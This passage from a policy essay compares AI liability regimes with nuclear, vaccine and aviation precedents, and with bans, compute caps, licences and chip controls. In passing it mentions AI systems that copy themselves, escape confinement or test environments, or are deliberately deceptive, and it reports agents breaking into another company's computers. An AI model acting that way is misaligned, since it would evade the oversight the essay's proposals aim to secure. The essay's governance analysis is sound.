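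In theory, the Act's cap gives an operator less reason to prevent an accident costing more than $16 billion. But the shared layer should give every owner a reason to watch the others, because a company with ten reactors could owe more than $1.6 billion for another company's mistake. After Three Mile Island, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. They were also facing public anger and stricter regulation, so the shared layer can't fully explain why they did it.

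Japan shows that removing the cap is not enough. Its law made nuclear operators strictly liable without limit, and the Fukushima disaster still happened. In 2016 Japan's economy ministry estimated the total cost at 21.5 trillion yen, nearly $200 billion. The operator, Tepco, could not pay this, and the government had already taken control of the company to keep it going. The disaster shows that a large, well-known company with unlimited liability may still neglect a danger its own engineers have discussed, though one accident cannot show how many others strict liability prevented.

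A few AI developers could copy the nuclear industry's shared layer of coverage. Five companies would each have to promise to pay about $3.2 billion to match the reactor owners' combined promise, and the richest could afford it. The fund would still cover only about 8% of the damage in Ramakrishnan's $200 billion example. AI developers might also be worse than nuclear operators at monitoring one another. Nuclear operators mostly sell electricity in different regions and can share safety knowledge, while AI developers compete for the same customers and keep their methods secret.

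Kierans and colleagues suggest that a cap on liability could persuade AI developers to adopt strict safety standards voluntarily, with certification by a federal body. Price-Anderson is weak support for this idea, because nuclear operators have to meet safety standards to keep their licences. Kierans and colleagues also acknowledge that a cap does not reduce the risk of harm. If legislators capped AI developers' liability before creating a serious licensing system, developers would get the protection that nuclear operators have without their main obligation, which is to meet the safety standards required for a licence.

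### Childhood vaccines

In the early 1980s, American parents sued the makers of the DTP vaccine, which protects children against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, claiming that the whooping cough component had caused brain damage. Later research gave little support to this claim, but manufacturers could not be sure how juries would decide. Insurance became hard to buy, the price of a dose rose many times over, and companies left the market. By the end of 1984 only one still supplied the vaccine, and health officials asked doctors to postpone some booster doses.

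Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. A family now has to apply to a federal programme before suing the manufacturer. The programme, funded by a tax on each dose, pays for recognized injuries whether or not anybody was careless. In the 1990s manufacturers replaced the old whooping cough component with one that had fewer side effects, so protection from lawsuits did not stop them from making safer vaccines.

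These lawsuits are imperfect evidence about strict liability, because they relied on product liability, including claims about defects and poor warnings. But they show that fear of juries can lead manufacturers to stop selling a useful product even when the scientific evidence is on their side. Vaccines were especially vulnerable because they made little money and, like some of the AI systems Ramakrishnan describes, also benefited people who never paid for them. The leading AI developers have fast-growing revenues, so they would be less likely to leave the market, but they might withdraw uses that bring many lawsuits and little money, such as medical advice.

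The period after 1986 gives little support for protecting AI developers from lawsuits. Congress replaced most vaccine lawsuits with compensation but kept strong regulation. The Food and Drug Administration has to approve a vaccine before anyone can sell it, and the 1986 Act required doctors to report certain injuries. A tax on each dose works well to fund compensation because vaccine injuries are rare but regular, so officials can estimate how much money they will need. They could not make that estimate for an AI catastrophe that has never happened.

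### Small aircraft

American manufacturers shipped more than 17,000 small aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986. The industry blamed lawsuits, some of them about planes that were decades old, although recession and a large supply of used planes also hurt sales. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which barred most lawsuits against the manufacturer of a small plane once the plane was 18 years old. Cessna resumed making piston-engined planes, but industry sales never got close to their earlier level.

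The age limit let the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok study what happened when a plane's manufacturer stopped being liable for it. In 2012 they reported that the probability of an accident fell by about 14%. Owners seem to have become more careful once they could no longer expect the manufacturer to pay. They retired old planes, flew less at night and filed flight plans more often.

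This is the best evidence here that liability can make accidents more likely, and it fits Shavell's point that people who expect compensation have less reason to protect themselves. But pilots have unusual control over their own safety because they can check the weather, refuse to fly or replace the plane. The closest match in AI is a business that chooses to run an agent and decides what the agent may do.

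The 1994 law also left manufacturers liable for planes less than 18 years old, so they still had a reason to design safe ones. After 18 years of flying, a serious design flaw has usually come to light. AI companies tend to replace their best models within a year or two, so the same 18-year limit would leave them liable for most of a frontier model's working life.

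## Tiered liability compared with bans, compute caps and licences

Aguirre separates AI developments that governments must prohibit from systems they must manage. He would prohibit a runaway to superintelligence, and he relies on hard compute caps because he wants the definitions to be "as crisp as possible". Powerful general systems already exist and raise many borderline questions, so he would manage them through liability and licences.

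In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre writes that the "Gate must remain closed" to full AGI, but neither his liability rule nor his licences would ban it outright. A company could build AGI if it satisfied the regulator or, before a regulator existed, if it was willing to risk paying damages.

He admits that liability is "not the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risk to the public", and says that AI will need powerful regulators, as aviation and medicines do. He still wants liability first, partly as a stopgap, because he thinks legislators could pass it sooner.

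### Four tests for choosing between liability and regulation

Economists often compare liability with regulation using four tests from Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). The tests are who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Sarel's *Restraining ChatGPT* (2023) applied them to ChatGPT and found that they mostly favoured liability. Its main example was a lawyer who copies a false statement about property law into a brief. The developer of a system in the triple intersection could cause far more damage, and the tests then give different results.

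Developers know more than any regulator about their own systems and what each precaution would cost. This favours liability, because a company that expects to pay for accidents will use what it knows, while a regulator might order the wrong precautions. Shavell made an exception for general knowledge that no company wants to pay for because its competitors would benefit too. Sarel thought this exception hardly mattered for ChatGPT, but it matters much more for highly capable agents because, as Weil points out, research on how to control them is a public good.

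A company worth $1.4 trillion could pay for most accidents but not for a $10 trillion catastrophe, so ability to pay is a reason to use liability for those accidents and regulation for such a catastrophe. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that safety rules and taxes based on expected harm can work even when a company has few assets.

Companies may escape lawsuits when harm is spread thinly over many people, takes years to appear, or can't be traced to whoever caused it. An agent that attacked a hospital would do its damage quickly and to an obvious victim. But someone whose bank password is stolen with AI's help may never learn that AI was involved, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). Courts could make up for the lawsuits that companies escape by raising damages. Shavell would divide the harm by the probability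 that the company has to pay, so a company that pays only a quarter of the time should owe $40 million for a $10 million loss. But larger awards would bankrupt companies sooner.

Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Liability can still be cheaper than regulation, because nobody sues until there has been an accident, while a regulator has to inspect safe companies as well as dangerous ones. That advantage is small when only a handful of companies build frontier systems. If an agency to inspect them cost $300 million a year, it would pay for itself by lowering the annual chance of a $200 billion disaster by 0.15 percentage points.

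The tests therefore favour regulation for catastrophes, mainly because the companies could not pay. Shavell concluded that governments should directly constrain activities with serious hazards to health or the environment. But in a companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), he found that using both liability and regulation is generally best, because regulators have imperfect information and companies sometimes avoid paying. In a passage that Sarel quotes, he adds that the regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need without liability, since the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to do more than the standard requires.

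Sarel warns that liability and regulation can also weaken each other. A regulator may relax because it expects lawsuits to keep companies careful. A company that escapes liability by obeying the regulations has no reason to do more than they require. Aguirre's plan would encourage such minimal compliance, because he would eventually let companies use compliance as their safe harbour.

### One model under four rules

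Suppose a company plans to train a general model with 8 × 10^26 FLOP and sell it as an agent that works alone for days. Nobody can be sure before training whether the model will be able to copy itself to other computers or improve itself without help. The table compares four rules that a government could apply.

| Rule | What somebody has to know beforehand | If the rule misses a dangerous model | If the rule catches a harmless model |
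|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on listed properties | whether the model will have a forbidden property | the company may release it | the company has to abandon it |
| Compute cap | how much compute the company will use | the company may release it | the company has to train a smaller one |
| Licence | whether the model is safe enough, judged before training and again before release | it goes on sale with official approval | customers lose a useful product |
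| Tiered liability | how a court would classify the model and how much harm it might do, both of which the company has to guess | victims have to prove carelessness | the company pays even for accidents that it took reasonable care to avoid |

Aguirre suggests in a footnote that governments should forbid AI that replicates and evolves, is designed to escape confinement, can improve itself autonomously, or is deliberately deceptive and malicious. Some of these properties are harder to check than others. A company knows from the start whether it is designing a system to escape, but it may learn only after training whether the system can improve itself. The wording would also cause disputes, because an agent that starts a second copy of itself to share a task is in a sense replicating, and a badly drafted ban would outlaw ordinary office software.

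The compute cap requires the least judgment. The planned training run is below Aguirre's cap, so the company could go ahead no matter how dangerous the model turned out to be. Another company that needed 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP to train a model that only forecasts the weather would have to stop.

Aguirre also expects cheaper hardware to make caps harder to enforce. By his figures, enough chips to reach his speed cap cost about $500 million in 2025. He cites a study finding that the same computing performance costs about 30% less each year. If prices keep falling at that rate, those chips would cost about $14 million in 2035, so regulators would have far more companies to watch.

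A licence lets a regulator assess the model itself. The regulator could approve the training run, test the finished model and block its release if it escaped from the test environment. But the tests might miss something. The regulator might also become too cautious, because an official who approves a model that causes a disaster will probably get more blame than one who blocks a useful product.

Under tiered liability, courts have to classify an agent only if it hurts somebody. This is an advantage when accidents are small, because companies can learn from each judgment, but it helps little if the first serious accident is a catastrophe.

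Liability also lets each company decide whether to release a model based on its own estimate of the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry about something like a "winner's curse", in which the companies most eager to release models are the ones that judge them safest, even if that judgment is irrational. The agent in an earlier example would earn its developer $300 million and might do $40 billion of damage, so a strictly liable company would release it only if it thought the chance of disaster was below 0.75%. Suppose the true chance is 1%, and five companies with such agents estimate it at 0.2%, 0.6%, 1%, 1.4% and 1.8%. Their estimates are right on average, but the two most optimistic companies would release their agents. A licence would hold all five to one standard, though the regulator's estimate could also be wrong.

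### Should tort law fill gaps or come first?

Van der Merwe and colleagues, writing in Lawfare in May 2024, would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. They want tort law to fill the gap until regulation arrives and to support the regulator afterwards. Courts can judge each case in light of current technology, and companies may find it harder to influence judges in many states than to capture one agency. The prospect of damages also gives companies a reason to obey rules when a regulator would struggle to detect violations.

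There are several reasons not to rely on liability alone, besides the difficulty of proving causation and collecting enormous sums. Judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider full liability unfair. A case can take years or even decades, and most claims settle, which does little to clarify the law for other companies. Election interference may damage a whole country without giving any voter grounds to sue.

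Weil replied in Lawfare that August, arguing that tort law should be the "centerpiece" because the basic problem is that developers put other people at risk without bearing the cost. He compares AI with climate change, where a tax works well because economists can estimate the damage from another ton of greenhouse gas, but nobody can trace a particular flood to one factory. With AI, nobody can say how much a particular developer decision adds to the risk, but investigators can often trace an accident to a system. The same argument counts against Trout's proposed fee on training runs.

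Weil also thinks regulators are good at enforcing established precautions but bad at getting companies to discover new ones, whereas strict liability would reward companies for discovering them. He agrees that courts develop the law slowly, so he wants legislators to settle the liability rules early.

Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that strict liability gives companies a clear reason to do more than regulations require, and Weil accepts that regulation has to fill some gaps. They disagree mainly about whether the fear of having to pay damages would be enough to restrain a company before a catastrophe.

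Weil writes that no set of rules would ensure the safety of arbitrarily capable AI, "short of enforcing a global ban" on models above some level of capability. This criticism of regulators seems to strengthen the case for a ban. If companies can do little except wait for better safety tools, a ban would make all of them wait, while liability would restrain only those that believed in the danger and had enough to lose.

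In 2024, Ramakrishnan and his co-authors said that the best mix of negligence and strict liability needed further study. In his 2026 article, he prefers negligence, and he now writes that as models grow more dangerous, it will become "increasingly untenable" to rely mainly on remedies after the harm.

### Races between developers

Weil lists several problems that liability handles badly, and races between developers are among the most serious. If Meta published a model and terrorists used it to build a bioweapon, a court could plausibly hold Meta liable. But suppose Chinese developers learned from the model, OpenAI rushed to stay ahead of them, and OpenAI's next model injured somebody. No court would make Meta pay, even though its release contributed to the injury. Weil therefore thinks governments may need to regulate open models directly.

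A company might also race even when it knows it would be liable. Suppose two companies, each worth $1.4 trillion, have an equal chance of winning a market worth another $1 trillion. If one of them waits six months for better safety tools, its chance of winning falls to 30%, which costs it $200 billion on average. Waiting also lowers its risk of a ruinous disaster from 1% to 0.5%, but saves it only $7 billion on average, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. It would wait only if it stood to lose more than $40 trillion in a disaster. If a licence or a cap made both companies wait, neither would fall behind.

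Weil suggests international coordination and antitrust exemptions that would let competitors agree to slow down. He also suggests prizes and other subsidies for safety research. He accepts that companies may be unable to protect their models from hackers working for a powerful state, however much they would owe after a theft. He would combine security rules with direct government help.

### The case for prohibition

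Some people think that governments should ban the most dangerous AI instead of making companies pay for the harm it causes. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by staff of the campaign group ControlAI, assumes that nobody can control an AI more intelligent than people. It adds that nobody can predict how intelligent an advanced AI will be.

*A Narrow Path* proposes a plan with three phases. Countries would first adopt measures strong enough to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep those measures in place despite rivalry between countries. In the last phase, scientists would learn to measure intelligence properly and to build AI that is safe by design.

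Aguirre describes the plan as more centralized than his own, because it would put all frontier development under a single international body and use outright bans instead of graduated restrictions. He endorses it as well, but thinks it would need even more political will.

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* lists policies that individual countries could adopt immediately. They would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and prohibit dangerous capabilities such as automated AI research and hacking. Before running an AI, companies would also have to show that it would not use forbidden capabilities. This is more practical than requiring proof that the AI lacks those capabilities, because a company could rely on good controls. But OpenAI's agents already carry out research tasks and have broken into another company's computers, so a strict reading would restrict existing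 systems too. ControlAI might welcome that, but it would make the policy much harder to pass.

Supporters of prohibition can object that liability lets companies do things that nobody should be allowed to do, provided they pay for the harm. Suppose a company expects to earn $50 billion from a model that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per life, the expected harm is $10 billion. Strict liability would let the company go ahead, even if it were fully insured and certain to pay. An economist might approve, because the gain exceeds the expected harm. Many other people would say that no company may risk a million lives without the consent of those at risk.

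Legal scholars discuss a similar choice between property rules and liability rules. Under a property rule, a company needs the owner's consent before it takes something, while under a liability rule it can take the thing and pay for it. Sarel cites Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed's classic argument that liability rules work better when the two sides cannot easily bargain. An AI developer cannot bargain with everyone its model might hurt. But this argument supports liability only if money can compensate the victims, as it can when a hospital has to repair its computers but not when people die.

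Prohibition would also face much stronger commercial opposition than some earlier bans. Aaron Scher's *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* puts the market for CFCs, the industrial chemicals banned by the Montreal Protocol, at about $10 billion at the time, compared with $4 trillion for Nvidia's shares. The comparison is rough, because one figure measures a market and the other a company's value, but AI is clearly a much larger industry. Scher adds that superintelligence could destroy whoever builds it, which gives governments a selfish reason to stop. Aguirre makes a related point about cloned or genetically engineered "supersoldiers", which militaries probably could develop but have chosen not to.

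### Injunctions as a bridge

Aguirre wants the liability statute to let judges halt activities "clearly in the danger zone", in case the fear of damages is not enough to deter companies. With an injunction, a judge could stop one company's training run before legislators had agreed on a ban, and without deciding whether every similar run should be illegal.

Judges are usually reluctant to order someone to stop an activity before it has hurt anyone. The person asking for the order normally has to show that serious harm is likely and that money would not repair it. Money would not repair a catastrophe, but nobody can prove that a particular training run will probably cause one. Legislators could instead list warning signs, such as an earlier version of the system having copied itself to an outside computer, and the judge would only have to decide whether one had occurred. This would also make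 a ban on listed properties easier to apply, because the ban would rest on evidence about a real system.

An outsider can ask a judge to stop a dangerous training run only if they learn of it in time, so injunctions would work best alongside Aguirre's requirement that companies report large runs. A competitor might also seek an injunction just to delay a rival. Legislators could prevent this by letting only the government apply, although a government that favoured the industry might then never apply. Injunctions would be most useful for a few months at a time, while a regulator investigated or a legislature debated a permanent rule.

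### Foreign developers

A foreign developer could ignore an American court's order to stop training unless it had staff, assets or customers in the United States. Strong domestic rules might also lead American companies to move their work abroad. Sarel calls this "regulatory arbitrage", and Weil acknowledges that it affects liability and most other domestic regulation. Aguirre says the EU's AI Act already has a similar problem, because it is weakly enforced against American companies and does not prevent them from developing AGI.

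Aguirre's liability rule covers the companies that host a system as well as those that create it, which would help in the common case where a foreign developer's agent runs in an American data centre. If the agent damaged a hospital, the hospital could collect from the data centre's owner. It could not do so if the agent ran on servers abroad. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's liability judgments, but he doubts that the United States and China would agree to one.

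Chip controls could work where courts have no jurisdiction. In Aguirre's plan, each chip signs messages with a secret key, so that an inspector can time its reply. A chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres, because no signal travels faster than light. The manufacturer could also limit the size of a cluster by restricting which other chips each chip connects to.

These controls would stop a foreign company that depended on such chips, but not a country that made its own chips without the controls. Aguirre therefore thinks that the United States and China must each decide, for their own reasons, not to build superintelligence. They could then sign an agreement with other countries and use the chips to check that everyone kept to it.
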